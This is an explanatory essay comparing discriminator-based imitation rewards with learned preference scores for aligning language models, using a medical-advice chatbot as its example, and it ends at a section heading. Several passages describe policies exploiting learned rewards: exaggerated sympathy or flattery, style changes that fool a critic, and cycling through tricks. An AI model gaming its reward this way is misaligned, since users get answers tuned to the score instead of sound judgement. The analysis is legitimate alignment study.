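# Discriminator-based and preference-based rewards as routes to aligned behaviour

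## Two ways to learn a reward from people

When nobody can write a formula for good behaviour, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can train a system with a reward learned from human data. One way is to train a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes examples of the wanted behaviour from the system's own output, and reward the system when the discriminator classifies its output as an example. Another is to train a preference model on people's choices between pairs of outputs, and reward the system for output that people would probably choose. Discriminator-based rewards come from research on imitation, much of it in robotics, while preference models are a standard part of how companies train chatbots. Both are used for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, without harmful side effects.

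### Policies, rewards and two kinds of data

A language model that answers patients' medical questions writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns every possible next token a probability that depends on the question and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Researchers call the model being trained the policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses. In robotics, a policy is a rule that chooses the robot's movement based on its situation.

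A reward is a numerical grade for an output. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces outputs, each output receives a reward, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. In the standard formulation, set out in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward. The rules of a board game supply the reward, but no rule supplies one for answers to "I've had a headache for three days, what should I do?", so the developer turns to doctors.

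One way to learn a reward is from answers that doctors write, called demonstrations. These are drawn from a reference distribution, which describes how often doctors would give each possible reply. For example, some share would recommend rest and a painkiller, and another share would first ask about the patient's other symptoms. Demonstrations show good answers, so the bad ones have to be inferred. Another way is to have the model write two answers and ask a doctor to mark the better one, which yields a comparison. Both answers may be poor, and the one the doctor would have written may never appear. Demonstrations are typically more expensive to collect than comparisons, according to the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026).

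OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a real case similar to this example. Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and access to the internet but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared those replies with the output of several models, 3,500 responses in all, and rated OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 Instant above the physicians. OpenAI presents this as an evaluation, so it doesn't test either training method. But it is relevant to choosing between them, because a method that aims to reproduce what physicians write is less obviously appealing if other physicians prefer the model's answers.

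### Supervised fine-tuning and compounding error

The simplest way to use demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer adjusts the model to raise the probability of every token in each doctor's answer, given the question and the doctor's preceding tokens. SFT involves no reward and no trial and error. Roboticists call the same procedure behavioural cloning.

Its known weakness arises because every prediction in training follows text that a doctor wrote, while in use the model continues from its own text. Suppose a patient describes chest pain after meals and the model's first sentence states as fact that the cause is heartburn. Few doctors' answers begin that way, so the model has little data to guide its next prediction, and another error becomes more likely. Osa and colleagues connect this with covariate shift, the statistical term for a learner meeting situations that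 the expert's examples did not cover.

If each step succeeds with probability *p* and no error is ever repaired, then *t* steps all succeed with probability *p* to the power *t*. At 99% per step, a hundred steps all succeed about 37% of the time. In a classic analysis by Ross and Bagnell, revisited in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), the total loss over a task of *H* steps can grow with the square of *H*, because an error can occur at any step and an early one can cost reward at every step that remains.

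Foster and colleagues proved that quadratic growth in the number of steps, *H*, is avoidable if the model can represent the expert's policy, uses the same parameters at every step, and is trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models. When the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the reward lost relative to the expert then grows only in proportion to *H*, and it need not grow with *H* at all if the total reward at stake is fixed.

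The assumption that the model can represent the expert is the fragile one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when it fails, next-token training can produce a model much further from the expert than the best one available, by a factor that grows with the length of the output. They also proved that no objective that adds up token-by-token losses avoids this problem in general.

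*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that shows the mechanism. The researchers gave language models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet the best of them fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. When the researchers planted more errors in the record of earlier turns, the models did worse on later ones. Larger models were no less prone to this, though models that reason at length before answering largely escaped it. The models tested had been trained with more than SFT, so the result concerns the hazard of a model continuing from its own output, whatever its training. It is still a reason to be interested in methods that train a model on text it has generated itself, as reinforcement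 learning does with either kind of reward.

### The two directions of KL divergence

To say how far a model is from the doctors, one needs a measure of distance between distributions. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average, over outputs *y* drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much more probable the output is under P than under Q. It equals zero when the distributions are identical. Swapping P and Q changes the value, and much of the dispute over the two kinds of reward depends on which distribution comes first.

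Suppose replies to the headache question fall into three kinds, and compare two invented models with the doctors.

| Kind of reply | Doctors | Broad model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest and a painkiller | 49.5% | 35% | 98% |
| Questions about other symptoms | 49.5% | 35% | 1% |
| Advice to stop a prescribed drug | 1% | 30% | 1% |
| Forward KL(doctors‖model) | | 0.31 | 1.59 |
| Reverse KL(model‖doctors) | | 0.78 | 0.63 |

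Forward KL weights each kind of reply by how often the doctors give it. The narrow model almost never asks questions, which doctors do half the time, and that omission accounts for nearly all of its bad score. Reverse KL weights each kind by how often the model gives it, so it heavily penalizes the broad model for dangerous advice that doctors hardly ever give. Minimizing forward KL therefore tends to spread probability over all the kinds of reply doctors give, at the risk of including some they don't give. Minimizing reverse KL tends to concentrate it on some of the doctors' kinds of reply and drop the rest, which can also do harm in a medical adviser.

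In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert shows that the SFT loss equals the forward KL from the data to the model, plus a constant that training cannot change. Reinforcement learning corresponds to the reverse KL because it draws its samples from the model.

The contrast arises only because both invented models are imperfect. A model that reproduced the doctors' percentages exactly would score zero in both directions. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the textbook picture holds when the model is too rigid to fit its target, and that fully optimizing a flexible model in either direction can recover a target with many peaks. Language models are very flexible, so what they converge to depends at least as much on the target as on the direction.

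### The KL penalty

A policy that simply maximizes a reward has no reason to keep any variety. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out, the plain objective drives a language model to a degenerate distribution, with all the probability on whatever scores highest. The common remedy is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a fixed earlier model, usually the one that SFT produced. The policy then maximizes

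expected reward − β · KL(policy‖reference policy)

where β sets the price. The reference policy is a model, and should not be confused with the reference distribution, which is where the doctors' answers come from.

This objective has an exact solution. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, however high its reward.

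The first work to apply reinforcement learning from human preferences to language models adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen value. Later recipes mostly fixed a small β, and Lambert reports that several from 2026, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no divergence penalty. These recipes are for agents that use tools, and Lambert links the change to rewards from verifiers, which are programs that check whether a result is correct. Such rewards are harder to exploit than learned ones, so the success of these recipes is weak evidence that the penalty is unnecessary when the reward is a model's prediction of what doctors like.

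### Data, reward and objective

People who argue about these methods often conflate three choices that a developer can make separately: what data to collect from people, whether to learn a reward from that data, and whether to maximize that reward or use it to match a distribution.

Both demonstrations and comparisons can be used with or without learning a separate reward. SFT trains on the doctors' answers without a reward, while adversarial imitation methods such as GAIL and AIRL use a discriminator to learn one from the same answers. With comparisons, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a preference model, usually on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the difference between two answers' scores determines the odds that one is preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs with no separate reward model. People outside AI also infer rewards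 from behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the example of a health economist who observes physicians' treatment decisions to estimate how they trade risk against benefit.

Maximizing a preference score and matching people's behaviour produce different policies when good answers differ. If doctors prefer the painkiller reply over the questions 55% of the time, a policy that purely maximizes their preference score gives everyone the painkiller reply, while a policy that matches the doctors gives each reply about as often as they do. The distinction is less sharp with a KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues show that maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing reverse KL to the reference policy reweighted by exp(reward/β). Penalized RLHF therefore also matches a distribution, but one constructed from an earlier model and a learned score, which may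 not describe how any group of doctors has ever behaved.

### What "safer" means

From here on, a method is "safer" than another if it has a lower chance of serious behaviour that the people supplying the data would reject. A safer method can still have lower average quality. For example, one medical model's answers might average nine out of ten but be dangerous once in a thousand, while another's might average eight and be dangerous once in a hundred thousand. OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. At one question each, the first model would give about 230,000 dangerous answers a week and the second about 2,300. A reader comparing single answers side by side would usually prefer the first model, even though the second is safer.

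Language models do very well on tests of medical knowledge, but their medical advice can still be unsafe. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took physicians' real requests for specialist advice and had specialists rate the possible actions. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and four clinical tools. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe.

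Omissions count as behaviour here. In the study by Wu and colleagues, they made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so a model does not become safe by refusing to answer. The standard is also based on what doctors would reject when they see it, which may differ from what they do. A tired doctor can write a demonstration that the same doctor would reject the next morning, and a model that imitated doctors perfectly would make such mistakes as often as they do. Errors that the doctors all fail to recognise would still meet this standard.

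Three positions follow from this background. The first is that developers should use a discriminator to train a policy to match demonstrations, the second is that they should optimize a learned preference score, and the third is that the two approaches are fundamentally one method and work best together. The positions differ on whether the reward should keep changing during training, whether training narrows the range of behaviour, how a policy exploits each kind of reward, and when matching a reference distribution is safer than increasing a preference score.

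## The case for matching demonstrations with a discriminator

Supporters of discriminator-based rewards think that a good set of demonstrations already specifies the behaviour a developer wants, and that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes poor use of it. SFT trains the model only on the demonstrators' text. A discriminator also learns from text the model writes, and the discriminator's score can then be used to reward the model for writing more like the demonstrators.

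### Generative adversarial networks

The technique comes from image generation. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two neural networks train against each other. A generator produces images. A discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that image x is real. Both networks train on the same quantity,

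average of ln D(x) over real images + average of ln(1 − D(x)) over generated images,

which the discriminator's updates increase and the generator's updates decrease. For imitation, demonstrations replace the real images and a policy replaces the generator.

If the policy stays fixed, calculus gives the best possible discriminator. An output x contributes p_demo(x) · ln D(x) + p_policy(x) · ln(1 − D(x)) to the total, where p_demo and p_policy are its probabilities under the reference distribution and under the policy. The contribution is largest when

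D*(x) = p_demo(x) / (p_demo(x) + p_policy(x)).

The log-odds of this discriminator, from which Kang derives the adversarial methods described below, have a simple form:

ln( D*(x) / (1 − D*(x)) ) = ln p_demo(x) − ln p_policy(x).

The right-hand side is the log density ratio, which measures how much more probable the output is among demonstrations than from the policy. We can estimate it without knowing either probability by training a classifier on enough samples of both kinds.

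In the headache example, the narrow model recommends a painkiller 98% of the time and asks questions 1% of the time, while doctors do each 49.5% of the time. The best discriminator gives the questions a 98% chance of coming from a doctor, or log-odds of +3.9, and the painkiller reply a 34% chance, or −0.7. If the log-odds are the reward, training moves the model towards asking questions, and the reward for questions shrinks to zero as their frequency rises to 49.5%. The advice to stop a prescribed drug gets a reward of zero because the doctors in this example give it as often as the model does.

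The narrow model's average reward is −0.63, which is by definition the negative of its reverse KL in the earlier table. Other ways of turning D into a reward correspond to other measures of distance. The GAN objective itself yields the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically by adding their KL divergences from their midpoint.

An image generator can learn by following the discriminator's gradient back through the pixels. Words are discrete, and a robot's designer rarely has a differentiable model of the robot's surroundings, so imitation methods instead use the discriminator's score as a reward for reinforcement learning.

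### Matching where the policy goes

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, brought GANs to control tasks. They considered a learner that has recordings of an expert, cannot ask the expert for more, and receives no reward from its environment. Their method, GAIL, compares the learner with the expert through the occupancy measure,

ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the policy has reached state s at step t, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. For a language model, the state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token.

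SFT fits only the first factor, π(a|s), and only in states that appear in the demonstrations. The occupancy measure also includes the second factor, how often the policy reaches each state. Suppose a model opens 5% of its replies about chest pain by saying the cause is heartburn, which doctors almost never do. The rest of each such reply lies in states that doctors rarely reach, so the mismatch appears in the occupancy measure even if each later sentence is reasonable given the first.

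Researchers already had a way to learn from an expert's whole trajectory, which was inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the inference of a reward from behaviour. IRL looks for a reward under which the expert outperforms every alternative by as much as possible, and ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy for that reward. In the version Ho and Ermon studied, IRL chooses the reward r that maximizes

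expert's expected r − max over π of [ π's expected r + H(π) ],

where H(π) is a bonus for acting unpredictably. They proved that the two stages together amount to matching the expert's occupancy measure.

A policy's expected reward equals the sum of ρ(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions, where ρ is the policy's occupancy measure. IRL compares the best policy for the current reward with the expert, and it can improve its objective by raising the reward for actions the policy takes less often than the expert and lowering it for actions the policy takes more often. Once the two occupancy measures are equal, changing the reward no longer helps. The reward thus acts as a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that they be equal. Each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy, so the resulting policy is the expert's. Learning a full reward and then optimizing it is therefore unnecessary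 if the goal is only to obtain the policy.

Exact matching fails in practice because recordings are finite and most states and actions never occur in them. A policy that matched the recordings exactly could never do anything unrecorded. Earlier methods avoided this by allowing only rewards that were weighted sums of hand-chosen features. These methods scaled well but could not reproduce an expert whose behaviour the features did not capture. Ho and Ermon instead allowed any reward but penalised extreme ones. They chose the penalty so that the remaining mismatch equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures, which a discriminator can estimate. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), on imitation with several agents, still states the method in this form.

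### GAIL's training loop and first results

GAIL starts with a set of demonstrations, a policy and an untrained discriminator, and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Update the discriminator to give higher values to the demonstrations and lower values to the new recordings.
3. Score the new recordings with the updated discriminator and use the scores as rewards for one reinforcement learning step. Ho and Ermon used an algorithm that limits how far, in KL divergence, the policy can move at once.
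4. Discard the recordings and return to the first step with the new policy.

The reward in their version is equivalent to −ln(1 − D), which is always positive, so it can favour longer episodes whatever happens in them.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure run. The demonstrations came from policies they had trained on the true reward, not from people. For each task, they gave GAIL and behavioural cloning (the roboticists' name for SFT) the same few trajectories, each cut to about 50 state–action pairs. The table gives average scores on the true reward for five of the tasks, using the smallest data set for each.

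| Task (number of trajectories) | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah (4) | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper (4) | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Ant (4) | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid (80) | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (4) | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |

GAIL matched the demonstrator in three of these tasks, where cloning from the same data was nearly useless. Cloning improved a good deal with more data. It scored 3,719 on the half-cheetah with 25 trajectories, though its humanoid score was still low, at 5,661, with 240. On Reacher, in which an arm moves its tip to a target, cloning did better than GAIL with four trajectories, and adding an entropy bonus to GAIL narrowed the gap but did not close it.

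GAIL needed far more practice than cloning, which needs no interaction with the environment. GAIL's humanoid trained for 1,500 rounds of 50,000 state–action pairs, or 75 million in all, which Ho and Ermon say is comparable to what the demonstrators had needed to learn from the true reward. The experiments therefore support GAIL where demonstrations are scarce and practice is easy to get. They are weaker evidence for using it when a developer has a hundred thousand written answers, particularly since Foster and colleagues later proved that cloning's errors need not compound as badly as people had assumed.

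### Why GAIL leaves no reward behind

When the policy matches the demonstrations perfectly, p_demo and p_policy are equal everywhere and the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every input. Its log-odds are then zero for every action, so a second model trained from scratch with this discriminator as its reward would learn nothing from it. Before the match is complete, the discriminator captures how the current policy departs from the demonstrations, but a different model may not depart from them in the same ways.

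This matters when circumstances change. A policy that imitates doctors' prescriptions is of little use after a better drug arrives, whereas a reward that captured what the doctors were trying to achieve could train a new policy to use it. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called AIRL to recover such a reward. Their discriminator has a fixed form,

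D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a|s) ),

in which π(a|s) is the policy's own probability for the action. The algorithm knows that number and fills it in, so only f has to be learned. The log-odds are f(s, a) − ln π(a|s). At a perfect match D is still 1/2 everywhere, but this now requires f to equal the logarithm of the expert's probability for each action, which is far from constant. Something usable remains after training.

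The remaining quantity measures how good an action is compared with the alternatives in the same state, so it is still not quite a reward. It mixes what the expert wants with how the expert's surroundings work. For example, an expert might always walk round the left end of a wall to reach a door. A reward for stepping left at the wall and a reward for being at the door explain that behaviour equally well. If the gap moves to the right end, only the reward for being at the door is still useful.

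Ng, Harada and Russell had described this ambiguity in 1999. One can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to any reward, where s′ is the next state and Φ is any function of the state, without changing which policy is best. It is like paying people to enter a room and charging them the same amount to leave, so that no route gains from passing through. Because the additions don't affect behaviour, behaviour can't reveal whether they are there. AIRL gives them a place of their own by splitting f in two:

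f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h should absorb the additions, and g, which depends on the state alone, should be left as the transferable reward.

Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant under certain conditions. Kang lists four and shows that the result fails if any one of them is missing. The true reward must depend only on the state, each action must have a single certain outcome, and training must reach an exact match. Any two states must also be linked by a chain of states in which each neighbouring pair can follow from a common predecessor. Text generation meets the second condition, since adding a given token to a given text always has the same result. But it fails the fourth if the state is the text so far. Every partial answer then has exactly one predecessor, the same text without its final token, so no chain links the continuations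 of different texts. AIRL's guarantee therefore does not carry over to ordinary text generation, even in principle.

The method worked well in simulated control. In one experiment, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and Fu and colleagues moved the opening from the left to the right after learning the reward. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and they then shrank and disabled its two front legs. They trained a new policy from scratch on each recovered reward. Two listings on the benchmark site Wizwand, *Transfer Learning on Point Mass-Maze shifting (test)* and *Transfer Learning on Ant Disabled Morphology (test)*, reproduce the average scores.

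| Method | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, reward depends on state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy trained by GAIL, reused as it was | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

With a state-only reward, the point found the new opening almost as efficiently as with the true reward. The ant learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations, but it scored less than half of what the true reward made possible. Every other imitation method failed to move the ant forward. Restricting the reward to states hurt performance on the unchanged half-cheetah task, where the state-only version scored 892, against 1,840 for AIRL with an unrestricted reward and 1,643 for GAIL.

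Later work was less encouraging about transfer in general. *BC-IRL: Learning Generalizable Reward Functions from Demonstrations* (2023) tested learned rewards on start and goal positions absent from the demonstrations, and found that rewards from earlier IRL methods overfitted to the demonstrations.

### The first attempts with language models

Adversarial training was hard to apply to text, and early text GANs generally did worse than plain next-token prediction. TextGAIL (Qingyang Wu, Lei Li and Zhou Yu, 2021) attributed this to discriminators that were too weak to guide the generator, and used large pretrained models for both roles. Its discriminator compared a real text with a generated one instead of judging each alone. TextGAIL reported better quality and diversity than next-token training, but with models of the GPT-2 generation, and the chatbots that followed used preference models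 instead of discriminators.

In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar returned to demonstrations with a simpler design, training a classifier once and then leaving it fixed. According to *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), the classifier worked as a reward model for best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and the system returns the highest-scoring one. A fixed classifier avoids training two models against each other, but it measures only the difference between the demonstrations and the texts it was originally trained to tell apart from them. A policy that has changed since then may differ from the demonstrations in ways that those texts did not.

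### RARO: a critic that compares answers

Cai and colleagues used the full adversarial game in RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), presented at ICML 2026, to train models to reason at length before answering. Their data contain experts' answers but not the experts' reasoning. SFT does not fit this problem well because many chains of reasoning could lead to a given answer, and the answer's probability is a sum over all of them, which nobody can compute. With reinforcement learning, the model can produce any reasoning, and the reward depends on the answer.

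The discriminator, called the critic, is a language model that reasons before it gives a verdict. In the first design, it read one answer and labelled it "expert" or "policy". As the policy improved, the critic's labels became little better than guesses, and the policy's reward became mostly noise. In the final design, the critic reads an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question and either picks the expert's or declares a tie. On the arithmetic and mathematics tasks, the critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct pick, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake, so it does better to call a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. The policy receives 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. When the critic can't tell the answers apart, a tie gives the policy a steady reward instead of a random one. In one training run, the critic settled into calling a tie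 about 70% of the time.

RARO uses a single language model as both policy and critic, with different instructions for each role. This saves memory and lets one update train both, so a training step takes only 15% to 32% longer than with a verifier. RARO also keeps a replay buffer of the policy's past answers and draws half of the critic's training pairs from it. Without the buffer, the policy could cycle through a set of tricks, returning to an old one once the critic no longer detected it.

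Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards. In Countdown, the model must combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24, and the demonstrations came from OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 varied mathematics problems. The poetry task used roughly 40,000 published poems as expert answers, each paired with a short prompt written by GPT-5. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and, for poetry, how often GPT-5 judged the model's poem better than the published one.

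| Task and model size | SFT | Iterative DPO | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 35.7% | 33.0% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.0% | 34.2% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 42.3% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7B | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | none exists |

On Countdown, RARO achieved about 94% of the improvement that a verifier gave over the untrained model, which solved 2% of problems. On DeepMath at 7B, where the untrained model scored 44.2%, RARO achieved about 60% of the verifier's improvement. A likely reason for the difference is that checking a Countdown answer takes a line of arithmetic, while checking a DeepMath answer can require solving the problem again, and the critic is no better at mathematics than the policy.

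The Countdown model also learned to search, although the training data contained only finished expressions. It tried combinations, noted when a result was too high or too low, and backtracked. Its accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens of reasoning to 61.3% with 4,096. The SFT model stayed at 40.7% at every token budget, so it was ahead at 256 tokens.

Cai and colleagues created the preference pairs for the DPO baseline automatically, by treating each expert answer as better than a sample from the model, instead of collecting human judgements. The result is good evidence that an adversarial critic uses demonstrations better than DPO does, but the experiment did not compare RARO with RLHF on human preferences. The poetry scores also depend on one language model's ratings, in which the published poem still won or tied three times out of four.

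To find out which parts of the method mattered, Cai and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained the 1.5B model on DeepMath. Accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.4% without the replay buffer and to 35.9% when the critic could not reason first, both about the level of SFT. In both cases, the critic eventually labelled every comparison a tie. Accuracy was 36.9% with a critic that judged answers singly, 38.6% without the tie option, and 39.4% with separate models for the two roles. Cai and colleagues treat every part as essential, but the last two drops are about as large as the sampling error, so the evidence for the tie option and for using one model in both roles is weaker.

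RARO needed more training steps than training with a verifier to reach similar performance on Countdown, because the critic had to learn to tell answers apart before its rewards were informative. On poetry, the rewards of both the policy and the critic fluctuated throughout training. Stability is a long-standing concern with adversarial methods, including GAD, a related method for training a small model to imitate a larger one.

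### Keeping the critic away from style

A discriminator learns whatever distinguishes the two sources most easily. If doctors write in short paragraphs and the policy writes bullet points, formatting alone can tell them apart, and the policy will increase its reward by changing its formatting. RARO's mathematical tasks partly avoided this problem because the critic received only final answers, and an answer such as "y = x" has little style.

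Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with style differently, by changing the labels. They wanted a critic that could score the reasoning itself, where style is present throughout. A chain of reasoning from the policy counts as a good example if it reaches the same final answer as the expert's. The bad examples include expert reasoning with inserted errors. Both classes then contain text in the expert's style and the policy's, so the critic has to use something other than style to separate them.

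The resulting method, R-AIRL, beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and data set, covering school arithmetic, medical reasoning and broad scientific questions. On the arithmetic, the study's largest Qwen2.5 model scored 70.1% with SFT and 85.8% with R-AIRL. The count of seven is somewhat generous, because it uses the best of three versions of the reward for each combination. These scored every token, every fifteenth token or only the last. Scoring only the last token usually worked best, while scoring every token could leave accuracy far below SFT's, as when the same model scored 38.4% on the arithmetic. Using the learned reward to choose among 16 sampled answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points. The reward also located the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning with up to 86.1% accuracy.

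Relabelling makes the method less purely imitative, because checking whether two final answers agree is a kind of verification, even though the correct answer comes from a demonstration. The check also requires answers short enough to compare. It would be hard to apply to a poem or a page of medical advice, where two good replies may have no sentence in common, so the developer is left with a critic that may reward style. That may be acceptable for poetry, since style is much of what a poet demonstrates. But a medical chatbot that has learned a doctor's tone without the doctor's judgement is arguably worse than one that sounds like a machine.

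### The argument for matching

Cai and colleagues point out that collecting human preferences is slow and expensive, while expert answers to many kinds of question already exist, for example as highly rated posts on question-and-answer sites. The higher cost of demonstrations that Zeng and colleagues describe applies to newly commissioned answers. A hospital with years of written advice to patients has already paid for its demonstrations. That advice was also written for real patients by people with some responsibility for the outcome, unlike most preference labels.

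Adversarial training also reduces errors that SFT leaves uncorrected. The discriminator scores text that the model generates itself, so the model gets a low reward for the premature diagnosis of heartburn and learns to make it less often. But the discriminator can teach the model little about recovering from such a mistake, because demonstrations that don't contain the mistake also don't show how a doctor would recover from it.

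The argument most relevant to safety is that a policy that already matches the demonstrations can't earn more reward by exaggerating their features. Suppose doctors open 60% of their replies with a word of sympathy, and patients like it. A preference model fitted to patients' choices may give a higher score to every sympathetic opening, in which case a policy that maximizes that score will open with sympathy every time, and perhaps at length. Suppose instead that a policy trained against a discriminator opens 90% of its replies with sympathy. A sympathetic opening then has a log density ratio of ln(0.6/0.9), or −0.4, and a plain one has ln(0.4/0.1), or +1.4, so the reward pushes the policy back towards 60%. The same would apply to confidence, flattery, caution or length, provided the discriminator can detect the difference and keeps up with the policy as it changes.

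This is an advantage over any reward that has no natural stopping point. However, it is a property of the ideal discriminator, and actual critics fall short of it. For example, RARO's policy cycled through tricks when it was trained without a replay buffer.

### The ceiling

The obvious objection is that a policy that imitates its demonstrators perfectly is only as good as they are. In OpenAI's comparison, the panel preferred the model's answers to the physicians', so training the model to match the physicians' answers would presumably have made it worse in the panel's judgment. The objection grows stronger as models improve, because human demonstrations are the best available examples for fewer and fewer tasks.

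Supporters reply that a developer can choose the demonstrators, keep only their best work, or use answers from a stronger model. The ceiling is then set by the best examples available, which is high enough for many purposes. A model can also use a learned critic to select among its own attempts. When Cai and colleagues had RARO's 7B model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and used the critic to pick one through a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

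None of these results shows a language model outperforming its demonstrators. Cai and colleagues kept only the Countdown problems that GPT-5 solved, and the model that learned from those solutions reached 54.4%. In the poetry task, the published poets stayed well ahead of the model. RARO did better than other ways of learning from the same demonstrations but stayed far below the demonstrators' level, so its results can't show whether that level would limit it.

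A more ambitious reply is to use AIRL to recover what the demonstrators were trying to achieve and let the model pursue it by better means. The disabled ant did this in a small way when it found a gait that no demonstrator had used. But to get this result, Fu and colleagues took the learned reward out of the adversarial game and trained a new policy to maximize it. No discriminator was then comparing the ant with the demonstrations, so the reward would not have fallen if the new policy had exaggerated a behaviour that the reward valued by mistake. A developer who uses this method to exceed the demonstrators loses the protection against exaggeration, and has to trust the learned reward as much as someone optimizing a preference score has to trust that score.

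## The case for optimizing a learned preference score

Developers who trust a preference score argue that people recognise good behaviour more reliably than they produce it, so training a model on a score fitted to people's judgements can make it behave better than the best available demonstrations.

### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose a hundred doctors read two replies to the headache question. Reply A asks whether the pain came on suddenly and then recommends a painkiller, while reply B only recommends the painkiller. Eighty doctors choose A. The Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952, converts that share into a difference in reward:

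P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The reward gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds in favour of A are 80 to 20, or 4, so the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. An even split would give a gap of zero.

Zeng and colleagues set out one justification for the formula, in which each answer has a true reward, each judgement adds random noise to it, and the rater picks whichever answer then looks better. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like, the result is exactly this formula. On this reading, the twenty doctors who chose B share the others' values and happened to judge differently that day.

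The model also predicts the results of comparisons nobody has made. If 80% of doctors prefer B to a third reply, C, the reward gap between A and C is 2.77, and about 94% should prefer A to C. If only 70% prefer A to C, no set of rewards fits all three results. Only differences between rewards matter, because adding the same number to the reward of every reply to a question changes no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes the fitting as logistic regression on reward differences.

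In practice a developer can't ask a hundred doctors about every pair, and usually collects one judgement each on thousands of pairs. A neural network then learns to read a question and an answer and output a single number. It is often the SFT model with a new final layer. For each comparison, training reduces the loss

−ln σ( r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer) ).

For the hundred doctors, the average loss is 0.69 if the network scores A and B equally, and it reaches its minimum of 0.50 when A scores 1.39 higher than B. At a gap of 4 it is 0.82, worse than no gap at all, because the loss on the twenty doctors who chose B is now large. Minimizing the loss therefore requires the right degree of confidence as well as the right order.

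### From the reward to a policy

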